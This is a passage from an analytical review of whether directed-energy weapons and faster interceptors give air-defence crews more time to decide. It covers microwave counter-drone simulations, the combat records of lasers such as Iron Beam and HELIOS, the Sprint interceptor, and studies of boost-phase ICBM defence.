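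*A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) simulates a small microwave system with a 60 cm dish. Its beam is 7.5 m wide at a distance of 30 m, so it can be aimed much less precisely than a laser. In the simulation, a continuous 25 kW beam had a 51% chance of disabling a drone at 20 m and a 13% chance at 40 m. The time the beam had to stay on the drone grew with the square of the distance, as it does for a laser, from about 1.5 seconds at 20 m to 6 seconds at 40 m.

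Short, intense pulses worked far better. At a peak power of 500 kW, the simulated weapon needed only microseconds of exposure, because a single pulse can break down a component without heating it. The distance at which it disabled 90% of drones rose from about 18 m to 88 m, although another result in the same paper gives only about 45 m for pulses.

The effect on any particular drone is hard to predict. Jafari and Anbarjafari found that a simple calculation that left out random variation in aim, wiring and components overstated the chance of success by about 60%. They took their damage thresholds from experiments on different devices and called for tests on specific drones.

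A second simulation reports a much longer reach, but its inputs don't support that result. Khalil, Wang and Choi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements*, modelled a 200 kW microwave transmitter with a 1.5 m antenna that fires 1,000 pulses a second at a drone 1 km away. In their model, a vulnerable drone has a more than 99% chance of failing within about a tenth of a second, and a hardened drone has about a 20% chance after a full second. Each pulse lasts half a microsecond, so it carries only 0.1 joules as it leaves the antenna. By the paper's range formula, about 14 billionths of a joule would reach the drone. The researchers assume a vulnerable drone fails at 0.01 joules, about 700,000 times as much.

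Its finding about distance still holds, because the beam spreads as it travels, so 1% more distance means about 2% less energy on the drone.

Because the beam needs so little time on the target, a crew could in principle wait until a drone was almost at the keep-out distance before firing, but the short range removes most of that benefit. A Houthi Samad-2 drone, flying at 38.5 m/s, would cross the whole 88 m range in 2.3 seconds. The crew would have to decide before the drone came into range, then fire within those 2.3 seconds or let software fire. They would also have to keep people out of the beam. For the continuous 25 kW version, Jafari and Anbarjafari calculate that the public must stay at least 161 m away, about nine times the distance at which it reliably stops a drone.

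## What Iron Beam, US Navy lasers and others have done so far

Nearly all the targets that lasers have verifiably shot down in combat were drones, most of them slow. In trials, lasers have also hit rockets, mortar shells and a drone standing in for a cruise missile. To judge whether a laser gave anyone more time to decide, we need to know what the target was, how fast it flew and how early the crew began tracking it. Armed forces and manufacturers usually disclose the type of target, sometimes hint at its speed and rarely mention when tracking began.

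### Israel's prototypes and Iron Beam

Israel has the largest published record of using lasers in combat. The Israel Ministry of Defense announced in *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) that soldiers had intercepted "scores" of threats with prototype lasers less powerful than Iron Beam. The next day the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave the exact number as 35 drones, all launched by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, according to The Jerusalem Post. Later accounts put the number at about 40 and date the shootdowns to autumn 2024. The 35 drones were about 3.5% of the nearly 1,000 that Israel had shot down by all methods.

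The ministry praised "outstanding interception rates" but published neither the rates nor the drones' speeds. If the drones flew at 38.5 m/s, like the Houthis' Samad-2, a crew that saw one 10 km away had about four minutes to decide.

Israel's defence ministry called the 100 kW Iron Beam operational in September 2025 but did not hand over the first system to the IDF until 28 December. Binnie reports in *IDF receives first Iron Beam laser weapon* that the ministry said the laser had intercepted rockets, mortar shells and drones in trials, and that the defence minister spoke of "full operational maturity". Two months after the handover, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran, and Hezbollah soon joined in.

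Ynet's *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* described social-media footage of a laser apparently destroying a drone near the Lebanese border on the first night of Hezbollah's attacks. Army Recognition's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Linked to First Combat Intercepts of Hezbollah Rockets* also linked the laser to rocket intercepts, but noted that officials had not confirmed the engagements.

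Other reporters found that Iron Beam was hardly used, if at all. About a week into the war, Calcalist's *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon* reported that the laser had intercepted nothing. On 11 March, Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* called its use negligible and carried an IDF statement that the air force was still in the process of accepting it. The next day, the IDF said it had not used Iron Beam in the war and that the system wasn't ready for regular use, according to The Jerusalem Post.

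In August, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) cited a senior defence official who said that the IDF had received only one system and that it was still not operational. Senior officials at Rafael, the manufacturer, said it needed further adjustments, although Rafael's chairman had earlier expected the process to take a few days. NEWSru.co.il's *система лазерной ПРО "Ор Эйтан" станет полностью боеготовой лишь через несколько лет* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Calcalist's reporting, put full readiness three to four years away and reported that the IDF had not used the new system in the latest war with Hezbollah.

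The August account is better supported. It matches what the IDF said in March, and Rafael has a strong commercial reason to advertise a working weapon. The reports of combat use rest mainly on unconfirmed footage, and Globes notes that a forged clip of a laser destroying salvoes of missiles also circulated during the war.

That doesn't rule out some limited use. On 18 March NEWSru.co.il reported in a headline that the IDF had officially confirmed for the first time that the laser took part in operational activity, though this doesn't confirm a shootdown. On 1 May the air force said it had used Iron Beam "less" in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post, which leaves open that it was used at times. The Times of Israel's *Israel deployed laser system in UAE to help intercept Iranian missiles* relays a Financial Times report that Israel sent a version of the laser to the United Arab Emirates.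 Israel was deliberately vague during the war about its interception methods, so official silence is weak evidence that the laser wasn't used. The soldiers in the video, if it is genuine, may have been using one of the older prototypes.

The air force said in May that it would need 14 batteries for the laser to have a significant effect. That explains why one battery couldn't protect the country, but not why the IDF left it out of regular use. Zomer suggests budget pressure as one possible factor and reports that the ministry had ordered no further systems, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim in December that "numerous" others were already in production.

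The latest news is more hopeful. In June the ministry tested Iron Beam and Iron Dome together, running both from Iron Dome's control centre. In October, Walla's *פרסום ראשון* reported that a new laser would soon go to the northern border, at first against small drones guided by optical fibre and later also against cruise missiles. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* cited sources who expected Israel's lasers to be better integrated into its defences by the end of 2026, and reported strong progress in building more of them.

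Experts disagree about what Iron Beam can stop. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air and missile defence forces, told Globes that the laser was relevant only against drones and "certainly not against rockets". The ministry's trials included rockets and mortar shells, but they may not contradict Kochav because, unlike a battery on the border, a test team can choose the weather, the distance and the number of rockets. Yehoshua Kalisky, of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that the laser also struggles with swarms.

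### The US Navy's lasers

The US Navy first sent a laser to sea on a long deployment in 2014, and most of what it has published since is about tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 30 kW Laser Weapon System (LaWS) had already shot at drones in trials on land and at sea when the Navy installed it on USS Ponce. The Navy wanted to evaluate it in the Persian Gulf against swarms of small boats and drones, and declared it "operational" that December. Ponce stayed in the Gulf until September 2017, and the Navy then removed the laser. A demonstrator of up to 150 kW aboard USS Portland disabled a drone in a test in May 2020, but the Navy has since retired it too.

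The most widely fielded type, the Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy (ODIN), is a dazzler, a weaker laser that blinds or confuses cameras but doesn't shoot anything down. The Navy bought eight for its destroyers. By May 2026, seven were at sea and the eighth was ashore in California for training while its ship underwent maintenance, according to *Containerized Variant Of Navy’s Drone-Swatting HELIOS Laser Being Pushed By Congress* (Trevithick, 2026).

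A dazzler may make the decision to fire easier, regardless of its speed, because a mistake does less harm. If a crew dazzles a harmless drone by mistake, the drone loses its picture for a while and flies on. The crew can therefore act on weaker evidence than they would need to shoot it down. They still have to take care around crewed aircraft, because shipboard lasers risk causing permanent eye damage, according to the Congressional Research Service.

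The Navy's only laser in service that can destroy drones is HELIOS, a 60 kW weapon on the destroyer USS Preble. Trevithick, an editor at the defence news site TWZ, notes that the Navy still classes it as a research and development asset. HELIOS has downed drones in several tests, and TWZ reported that Preble used it against four drones in one series. This would test how quickly the laser can switch targets only if the drones arrived close together.

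In a 2021 land test, HELIOS also took the track of a "challenging, high-speed target" from the ship's combat system, followed the target with its own optics and "engaged" it, according to a manager at Lockheed Martin, which builds the weapon. In the statement as the Congressional Research Service reproduces it, the manager doesn't give the target's speed or say whether the beam brought it down.

The clearest American result against a missile-like target came in February 2022, when the Navy tested another Lockheed Martin laser, the Layered Laser Defense, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was a drone that represented a subsonic cruise missile. The drone glowed orange, smoke poured from its engine, and its parachute opened as it fell. This was the first time the Navy had defeated such a target in flight with an all-electric laser.

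The White Sands test shows much less about decision time, because the team knew what was coming and that they were allowed to shoot it. The published description has the drone "flying by", which suggests it was crossing and therefore easier to hit. The Navy had no plan to put this laser into service.

### What the Navy plans to field

The Navy has wanted for years to use lasers to shoot down anti-ship missiles, but this goal has become less visible in its plans. An August 2022 Navy chart showed two further stages of laser development after HELIOS, leading to a defence against anti-ship cruise missiles and later an improved one. The May 2024 version shows neither stage. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask whether the Navy has given up the goal and, if so, why.

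The Navy is still researching lasers to defeat anti-ship cruise missiles. Its 2026 budget request includes tests against stand-ins for these missiles, and describes a laser source it has developed as capable of defeating them. In December 2025 the Trump administration proposed a new class of battleship with two lasers of 300 or 600 kW each. The Congressional Research Service thinks lasers of that power, particularly 600 kW, could counter at least some anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy wouldn't buy the first ship until the early 2030s, and TWZ has reported moves in Congress to block work on it until its main weapons are mature.

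By a rough calculation, such a laser might let a crew wait about 2.5 seconds longer to fire at a missile 2 km away than an interceptor would. Suppose a 60 kW laser needs 5 seconds to disable a missile at 1.6 km. A 600 kW laser with the same optics would heat the missile ten times as fast, so it would need half a second at that distance, or about 0.8 seconds at 2 km. An interceptor averaging 600 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to fly 2 km. These figures are illustrative and ignore bad weather and thermal blooming.

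In the meantime, the Navy wants smaller lasers. It asked for $75.6 million for 2027 to develop a 150 kW laser that fits in a shipping container and to design 300 and 500 kW lasers. In April 2026 it disclosed that it had fired LOCUST, a laser on a pallet, from the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush. (LOCUST reportedly led to the closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas.) A House draft of the annual defence bill would add $5 million for a HELIOS in a container but cut $5 million from the Navy's wider directed-energy budget.

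In September 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, ordered faster fielding of laser weapons. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The question is no longer whether these systems work". That is fair for small drones on a clear day, but it is still an open question for cruise missiles. Twenty months earlier, as a fleet commander, Caudle had said the Navy should be "embarrassed" that it was not yet using such weapons widely.

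Caudle's reasons for the directive are mainly cost and ammunition supply, rather than time to think. Attackers are mass-producing cheap drones, and the war with Iran has used up a large share of American interceptors. A laser shot costs a few dollars, and a ship can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling. According to the Congressional Research Service, lasers also help indirectly against missiles, because a ship that uses its laser on drones keeps more interceptors for the missiles the laser can't stop. Having more interceptors left doesn't give the crew more time to respond to those missiles.

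### Ukraine, and claims without footage

The fastest target a laser has shot down in combat so far is probably one that Ukraine downed in November 2026. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky's office, announced on 25 November that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Geran, a Russian drone derived from the Iranian Shahed. Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*, examined the footage and judged that the target was almost certainly a Geran-4. Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, reports that the jet-powered drones fly faster than earlier models and leave Ukraine less time to detect them and shoot them down.

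This is the best example yet of a laser working when time was fairly short, but it doesn't show that the laser relieved the time pressure. A representative of Carmine Sky, the manufacturer, gave Blysk's reach as up to 1 km. Neither Cazalet nor Cook gives the drone's speed. If it flew straight at the laser at 150 m/s, it would cross that kilometre in 6.7 seconds. With a dwell time of 4 seconds, the operator would have to start firing within 2.7 seconds of the drone coming into reach, even if it were safe to destroy it overhead. In practice, somebody would have to decide whether to fire before the drone came within reach. An interceptor with a longer reach could engage the drone earlier and might leave time for another attempt.

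Beskrestnov called the shootdown a world first. Cazalet accepts that it may be the first laser shootdown of a jet-powered Geran, but points out that Ukraine had already claimed laser hits in February 2025, when the commander of its drone forces said that lasers were hitting "certain objects at a certain height". Türkiye, Russia and the United States have made similar claims about combat or border security. None of them released footage of the engagements, and Cazalet treats the claims as unverified.

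This leaves American laser use in the Middle East uncertain. Cook writes that the US military has acknowledged intercepting drones there with lasers, but she doesn't say when or where, how many drones, or what type. Her single sentence is not enough to confirm that lasers shot down drones in the 2026 war with Iran. If these interceptions happened, they were also against drones. Britain has been testing a laser called DragonFire, and Cook recalls that several prominent Ukrainians asked the British military to try it in Ukraine.

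### Were the crews short of time?

The next table shows how many seconds a target flying straight at a laser spends within the laser's reach. The three distances are the reach claimed for Blysk, the rough reach of US shipboard lasers and the maximum claimed for Iron Beam. The times are illustrative, and the dwell time has to fit within them.

| Target speed | Reach of 1 km | Reach of 1.6 km | Reach of 10 km |
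|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5 m/s (Samad-2 drone) | 26 s | 42 s | 260 s |
| 150 m/s (assumed jet-powered drone) | 6.7 s | 10.7 s | 67 s |
| 300 m/s (typical anti-ship missile) | 3.3 s | 5.3 s | 33 s |
| 1,000 m/s (fast anti-ship missile) | 1.0 s | 1.6 s | 10 s |

Lasers have mostly succeeded against targets like those in the top row, which leave time for a 5-second dwell and some hesitation even at the shortest reach. A laser with a reach of 1.6 km would have to start firing at a 300 m/s missile almost as soon as the missile came within reach. Even then, the missile would fail just before it hit the ship, far inside any sensible keep-out distance.

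Even a slow drone can leave little time, because small drones fly low and can appear from behind a hill or a building. One that comes into view 500 m away at 38.5 m/s arrives in 13 seconds, less time than the 1,000 m/s missile allowed when radar detected it at 28 km. Hezbollah's small drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, may well have given Israeli crews this little warning, but no published account gives the distance at which the crews first saw them. A laser could help in such cases because it doesn't have to launch anything.

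Globes reports that in March 2026 some drones flew undisturbed over northern Israel until helicopters or soldiers with rifles shot them down. The defenders had time to react but lacked a suitable weapon in the right place, so a weapon that could fire later would not have solved the problem.

In trials, lasers have beaten rockets and mortar shells, which move much faster than propeller drones, and a 2022 target that stood in for a cruise missile. But if the crew already knows the target is hostile, the trial doesn't test the decision that extra time is supposed to help with. To find out whether lasers ease the time pressure fast missiles put on crews, testers would have to mix hostile and harmless contacts, let the crew choose when to fire and record how long they waited. None of these accounts of combat and trials describes such a test.

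Crews also need to know how often the laser works before they can risk waiting until the last moment to fire. Israel has published the number of drones its lasers shot down but not the number they missed, and the published American accounts describe successful shots but give no overall success rate. Discussing HELIOS in April 2025, Admiral James Kilby, then the acting head of the US Navy, said he was not ready to "go all in" on buying lasers without "a relatively sure output in an action".

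## Faster interceptor missiles and guided shells

Crews still rely on interceptors against fast missiles, because no laser in service has shot one down. A faster interceptor is therefore the more immediate way to let crews wait longer before firing. The worked examples used a fixed average speed for each interceptor, but a real one starts from rest, so over a short distance its acceleration matters more than its top speed.

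### Acceleration, top speed and turning

Suppose an interceptor speeds up at a steady rate until it reaches its top speed, then holds that speed:

> Flyout time = distance ÷ top speed + top speed ÷ (2 × acceleration)

The first term is the time the flight would take at top speed all the way. The second is the time the interceptor loses while getting up to speed. If it meets the target before it reaches top speed, a different formula applies, in which top speed plays no part:

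> Flyout time = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration)

The next table starts with an interceptor that has a top speed of 1,000 m/s and accelerates at 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity (20 g). It then doubles either the top speed or the acceleration. All times are illustrative and in seconds.

| Distance to the intercept | Basic interceptor | Twice the top speed | Twice the acceleration |
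|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 km | 12.5 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| 40 km | 42.5 | 25.0 | 41.3 |

A higher top speed gains no time at 2 km, because the interceptor is still accelerating when it meets the target. At 40 km, it gains 17.5 seconds, while doubling the acceleration gains just over one second.

The case for faster interceptors in close defence is therefore weaker than the earlier example suggested. In that example, an interceptor averaging 1,200 m/s gave the crew 1.7 seconds more at 2 km than one averaging 600 m/s. To average 1,200 m/s over its first 2 km from a standing start, an interceptor would have to accelerate at about 147 g or more. The parts of Sprint, a very fast American interceptor of the 1970s, had to withstand only about 100 g, so a ship is unlikely to gain the full 1.7 seconds.

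An interceptor also has to turn towards its target, and the faster it flies, the wider it turns. The radius of a turn is the speed squared divided by the sideways acceleration. An interceptor that can pull 30 g sideways needs a radius of about 3.4 km at 1,000 m/s, but only 850 m at 500 m/s. Turning early therefore helps, because the interceptor is still slow. Interceptors have a minimum range partly because they need to launch, turn and settle on a course.

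Manufacturers publish little about interceptor performance. Figures from Norman Friedman, a specialist in naval weapons, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, put the air-defence versions of the US Navy's Standard Missile at 2.5 to about 4 times the speed of sound. These figures are unofficial but a reasonable guide to top speed. If the slowest and fastest versions both accelerated at 200 m/s², they would reach 2 km at almost the same time, but the fastest would reach 40 km about 16 seconds sooner.

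Other figures are less reliable. The widely quoted speeds of around Mach 2 for Tamir, Iron Dome's interceptor, and Mach 4 or more for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile and Patriot's PAC-3 have no clear official source. They are also quoted without acceleration, the figure that matters most at close range.

### Sprint: waiting for the atmosphere to sort the targets

In the 1960s, American engineers set out to build an interceptor fast enough to launch late, so that there would be more time to decide which of many falling objects were nuclear warheads.

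An intercontinental missile can release decoys and chaff (strips that reflect radar) along with its warhead. In space, where there is no air to slow them, a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path and are hard to tell apart on radar. Once they enter the atmosphere, the air slows the light objects more than the heavy ones. A defender who can wait until then has a much better idea of which object to shoot.

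The official histories confirm that this was a reason for Sprint's speed. In *Chapter 9. SPRINT MISSILE SUBSYSTEM* of its project history for the US Army, Bell Laboratories (1975), which led the work, writes that Sprint needed a short reaction time so that it could intercept a warhead after drag had separated it from debris and decoys. Kaplan (2008), in *Missile Defense*, an official history from the US Missile Defense Agency, likewise writes that Sprint "made possible" this use of the atmosphere as a filter.

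*Chapter 2. NIKE-X SYSTEM* describes how engineers planned to use the time in Nike-X, the programme in which Sprint began. Radar would sweep the tube of sky through which the objects were falling. Computers would then estimate each object's weight and how much the air slowed it, and Sprints would launch at the threatening objects as the computers identified them.

A typical Sprint flight would have lasted about 10 seconds and ended 40,000 feet (12 km) up, at a ground distance of 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). Its average speed, including the standing start, would have been about 2,200 m/s. Zeus, an older and longer-range interceptor, would have taken about 300 seconds to reach a target 100 nautical miles up and 300 away, an average of about 1,950 m/s. The two average speeds were similar, but Sprint stood out because it achieved its average within 10 seconds of launch.

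An example shows why those seconds mattered. Suppose a warhead falls at 7 km per second at 25 degrees below the horizontal, losing about 3 km of height every second. To meet it 12 km up after a 10-second flight, Sprint has to launch when the warhead is about 42 km up. An interceptor that needs 30 seconds has to launch when the warhead is about 100 km up, where the air is too thin to have separated any objects. If drag begins to separate the lightest objects at 90 km, the defenders have about 16 seconds to sort them before launching Sprint, and none before launching the slower interceptor. A real warhead slows as it falls, which would give them a little longer.

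Sprint's designers divided the propellant between the missile's two stages in a way that sacrificed some top speed for a smaller, more agile second stage. They also wanted quick control so that the ground radar would have time to pinpoint the right target. An agile interceptor can launch before the defenders have settled every detail and correct its course on the way. To save time at the start, the computers set the first turn before launch, and a gas-driven piston threw the missile out of its underground cell before the engine lit.

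Computers used nearly all the time this gained. Sprint, which was finally fielded as part of the Safeguard system, carried a nuclear warhead, so nobody could fire it without the president's authority, which would have reached the launch sites as coded messages. *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM* explains that once people had given that authority, Safeguard's computers identified the threats, chose the intercept points and generated the launch orders. The staff monitored this automatic operation and could take manual control. In the earlier Nike-X plan, people's only role after authorization was "augmenting and modifying system responses".

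*SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) reports that Safeguard's programs had to send the radar new commands at least every few milliseconds. No operator could have worked out from a screen, in 16 seconds, how quickly each of many objects was slowing down.

Sprint probably gave the president no more time either. In a large attack, Safeguard would first have fired Spartan, its long-range interceptor and the successor to Zeus. Spartan's flights lasted minutes, so it would have needed authorization to use its nuclear warhead well before Sprint did.

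Sprint is therefore a precedent for using an interceptor's speed to wait for better evidence, but only a computer could use that evidence in time. A crew watching an unidentified aircraft is waiting for signs that a person can judge, such as a change of course. Sprint is thus a better precedent for attacks with many objects than for a single doubtful contact.

Attackers could also reduce the benefit of waiting. The Nike-X planners assumed that better decoys would slow down like warheads until they were so low that the defenders had to fire at them. Sprint intercepted live targets in tests over the Pacific but was never used in war, so no one knows how well sorting warheads from decoys would have worked in a real attack. By Kaplan's account, the only Safeguard site operated from October 1975 to February 1976. Congress closed it because a Soviet attack could easily overwhelm it and because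 its interceptors' nuclear explosions would blind its radars.

### Guided shells

A shell reaches full speed before it leaves the gun barrel, so it loses almost no time accelerating. The US Navy developed a guided shell for a railgun, which fires with electric current instead of gunpowder, and then realised that ordinary guns could fire it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021) gives the shell's speed as roughly Mach 3 from the 5-inch guns on American cruisers and destroyers, and Mach 5.9 to 7.4 from the railgun. These figures come from Navy statements and press reports.

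Without air resistance, the shell would take about 2 seconds to fly 2 km from a 5-inch gun and about 1 second from a railgun, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic interceptor in the table. A guided shell could therefore give a crew 2.5 to 3.5 more seconds at that distance, which is more than they would gain from doubling a missile's acceleration. The advantage shrinks at longer distances because a shell has no motor and starts to slow down as soon as it leaves the barrel.

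The Navy mentioned the shorter flight as one of several features. A 2012 description listed "decreased time-to-target" with high velocity and manoeuvrability, all as means to effectiveness at low cost. The main arguments for the shell were price and supply. It cost an estimated $85,000 in 2018, while the Navy's air-defence missiles cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. A ship could store hundreds of shells, compared with a few dozen interceptors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, claimed a 5-inch gun could fire 20 a minute.

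In the 2020 edition of *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile*, the Congressional Research Service wrote that guided shells, the railgun or shipboard lasers might each be a "game changer" for defending ships. A year later, the Navy requested no money for the shell or the railgun in its 2022 budget. It had spent about $955 million on the railgun since 2005 and $142 million on the shell from 2012 to 2019. The Navy said it paused the railgun because of tight budgets, the difficulty of connecting the weapon to ships' combat systems, and progress on other weapons.

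The budget documents left open the possibility of resuming work on the shell after a further demonstration. The Trump administration has since revived plans for a railgun as part of its proposed battleship.

### Interceptors against hypersonic weapons

Many hypersonic missiles (Mach 5 or more) can manoeuvre in flight. Friedman argues that an interceptor should be at least as fast as its target so that it can move into position, and the Standard Missiles are not that fast. This is a sensible rule against a target that swerves, but not a strict requirement, because an interceptor that starts near the target's path can meet a faster target head-on. Sprint was much slower than the warheads it was built to stop, although it didn't need a direct hit because it was nuclear-armed.

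The main American project is the Glide Phase Interceptor, a ship-launched missile to destroy hypersonic gliders well before they dive at their targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track*, new funding has moved its expected delivery from 2035 to 2031. Northrop Grumman is developing it, with rocket motors from Japan, and expects to reach the preliminary design review by 2028. Because the design is at such an early stage, the missile's final speed is not yet known. Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays* attributes the program's last delay partly to technological problems.

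Backers of the new interceptor present it as a way to widen coverage and improve the chance of a hit. General Heath Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that the United States can now engage hypersonic missiles only at the very end of their flight. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new interceptor would add a layer to "help thin the herd". Collins (2024) had also described it as forming a layered defence with the missiles that ships already carry.

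In Israel, Rafael is also developing an interceptor for hypersonic missiles. Zomer reported in August 2026 that the reason was concern that Iran might use such missiles in future wars. Rafael gives no speed for the interceptor in that report, so we can't estimate from it how much more time decision-makers might have.

Adding a layer of defense far from the ship makes the crew decide sooner. The Mach 10 missile described earlier arrives eight minutes after its launch 1,000 miles away. To stop it 300 km out with an interceptor that averages 1,500 m/s, the crew must fire about 190 seconds after the enemy's launch, because the interceptor takes 200 seconds to get there. To stop it 30 km out with an interceptor of the same average speed, they could fire as late as 451 seconds after launch. These figures are illustrative.

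Over such distances, speed makes a large difference. An interceptor averaging 3,000 m/s would let the crew fire 100 seconds later at the missile 300 km out, but only 10 seconds later at the one 30 km out. A person could check a second sensor or consult a superior in those 100 seconds, but not in the second or two gained in a ship's close defence.

Whether the crew gets that time depends on how soon they have a usable track. Beyond the radar horizon, that track has to come from aircraft or satellites. The Missile Defense Agency plans to test this in fiscal 2027 as Project Maverick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027* explains that battle management software will combine data from remote sensors, which would let a weapon engage a target its own launcher can't detect. If a usable track took three minutes to form in the example above,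 the crew would have 10 seconds to decide with the slower interceptor and 110 seconds with the faster one.

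## Shooting down long-range missiles during launch: interceptor speed against decision time

Engineers usually choose a weapon first, and decision time is whatever remains. In plans to shoot down intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) during launch, they have instead set aside some seconds for the decision, then calculated how much faster and heavier the interceptor must be to make up for the delay.

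### Why the defence has only a few minutes

An ICBM's motors burn for three to five minutes, a period called the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. A defender who waits until then has to tell the warhead from decoys, as Sprint's designers had to. During the boost phase, the missile is a single large object with a bright exhaust and hasn't yet released decoys.

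The interceptor has to hit the missile before its motors finish burning, because after that the warhead is moving fast enough to reach its target. Even a hit in the last few seconds of the burn is too late. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, a technical analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that if a missile with a 10,000 km range lost thrust 4 seconds early, it could still travel about 8,000 km, enough to reach the north-western United States from North Korea.

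A hit also rarely destroys the warhead, which flies on and lands short of its target. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) gives the example of one type of North Korean missile, which the defence would have to hit within 227 seconds of launch to protect Alaska. The warhead might then land in Russia, a risk that whoever approves the shot would have to consider.

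### The 2003 American Physical Society study

In 2003 the American Physical Society, the main organisation of US physicists, released the best-known study of the problem, which Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher helped lead. The study group built computer models of missiles that North Korea or Iran might one day have, and the sensors and interceptors that might stop them. One model missile burned liquid fuel for up to 240 seconds, and two burned solid fuel for 170 seconds.

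The group assumed satellites better than any then in orbit. Even these would not see a missile until it had climbed above the clouds, at about 7 km. They would then have to follow it long enough to work out roughly where it was heading. The defence would have a firing solution, meaning a track good enough to aim an interceptor, 45 seconds after launch for the solid-fuel missiles and 65 seconds after launch for the liquid-fuel one.

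If the interceptor must hit 5 seconds before the motors burn out, the time left for flying and deciding together is:

> Solid fuel: 170 − 5 − 45 = 120 seconds
>
> Liquid fuel: 240 − 5 − 65 = 170 seconds

Interceptors would typically have to cover 500 km or more in that time, so each second spent deciding shortens a flight time that is already too short for most rockets. The full study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), gives the decision time that different interceptors would leave if they had to protect all 50 US states.

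| Missile | Interceptor's top speed | Where the interceptors would be | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, from North Korea | 6.5 km/s | Russia or the Sea of Japan | about 40 s |
| Solid fuel, from North Korea | 10 km/s | Russia or the Sea of Japan | 30 to 40 s |
| Liquid fuel, from Iran | 10 km/s | Persian Gulf | about 15 s |
| Liquid fuel, from Iran | 6.5 km/s | Turkmenistan or the Caspian Sea | about 30 s |
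| Solid fuel, from Iran | 10 km/s | Caspian Sea, plus Turkmenistan or Afghanistan | under 10 s |

Nobody had built interceptors like these. The 10 km/s design was twice as heavy as a Minuteman III, the American ICBM, and accelerated five times as fast. Basing interceptors in the best locations would also have required the consent of countries such as Russia.

A person would not get all of these seconds, because Barton and colleagues' "decision time" covers everything between the firing solution and the interceptor's launch, including sending messages between parts of the system and estimating what kind of missile it is. They conclude that in most situations the defence would have to fire within a few seconds of confirming the missile's launch, and the decision would have to be "almost automatic".

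The group also found that the defence often couldn't tell an attack from a peaceful space launch in time, so it would have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had cleared beforehand. Most intercepts of North Korean missiles would take place over China, and China or Russia might mistake an interceptor as large as an ICBM for an attack. A person would want time to resolve doubts like these.

Most of the study's assumptions favoured the defence. It assumed that the attacker had missile technology from the early 1960s and that the defender had anything that could begin to enter service within ten years. It also ignored countermeasures. Satellites at the time would have needed another 30 seconds to produce a firing solution, which would have used up most or all of the decision time in the table.

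North Korea had no ICBMs in 2003, so some people thought the solid-fuel case too pessimistic. It has since tested the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Wright notes that the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) gives that missile a burn time of 170 seconds, the same as the model missiles. The report concludes that American defences have little capability even against North Korea's ICBMs and will probably stay that way for 15 years.

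### Paying with faster rockets and more launch sites

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on costs, described this trade-off a year after the physicists did. In *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, Arthur and Samanta Roy (2004) divided each engagement into a "commit time", from the enemy's launch to the interceptor's launch, and the interceptor's flight. Designers could make up for a longer commit time by building a faster interceptor, or by adding launch sites so that each interceptor had a shorter distance to fly.

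With a commit time of 60 seconds, the defence would need seven sites with 8 km/s interceptors, or four with 10 km/s interceptors, to stop solid-fuel missiles launched from anywhere in Iran. With a commit time of 90 seconds, no number of sites would be enough at any interceptor speed up to 10 km/s.

North Korea is smaller, so a single site in the Sea of Japan could cover it. Against solid-fuel missiles, that site would need a commit time of 30 seconds with 6 km/s interceptors or 60 seconds with 8 km/s ones, so the extra 2 km/s would add 30 seconds.

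But commit time includes detection and tracking, which the physicists estimate take 45 seconds. A 6 km/s interceptor would have to launch 15 seconds before the defence knew where to send it, while an 8 km/s interceptor would allow 15 seconds to decide. In the Iranian case, a 60-second commit time also allows 15 seconds to decide, and the 45 seconds that a 90-second commit time would allow isn't achievable.

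Making an interceptor faster makes it much heavier and more expensive. Arthur and Samanta Roy's 8 km/s interceptor weighs about 3.5 tonnes, while their 10 km/s one weighs about 17 tonnes and carries the same 30 kg kill vehicle, the final stage that steers into the target. They estimated 20-year costs of $18 billion to $28 billion for the slower system and $25 billion to $37 billion for the faster one, in 2004 dollars. Barton and colleagues expected a kill vehicle to weigh at least 90 kg, so both interceptors would probably be heavier in practice.

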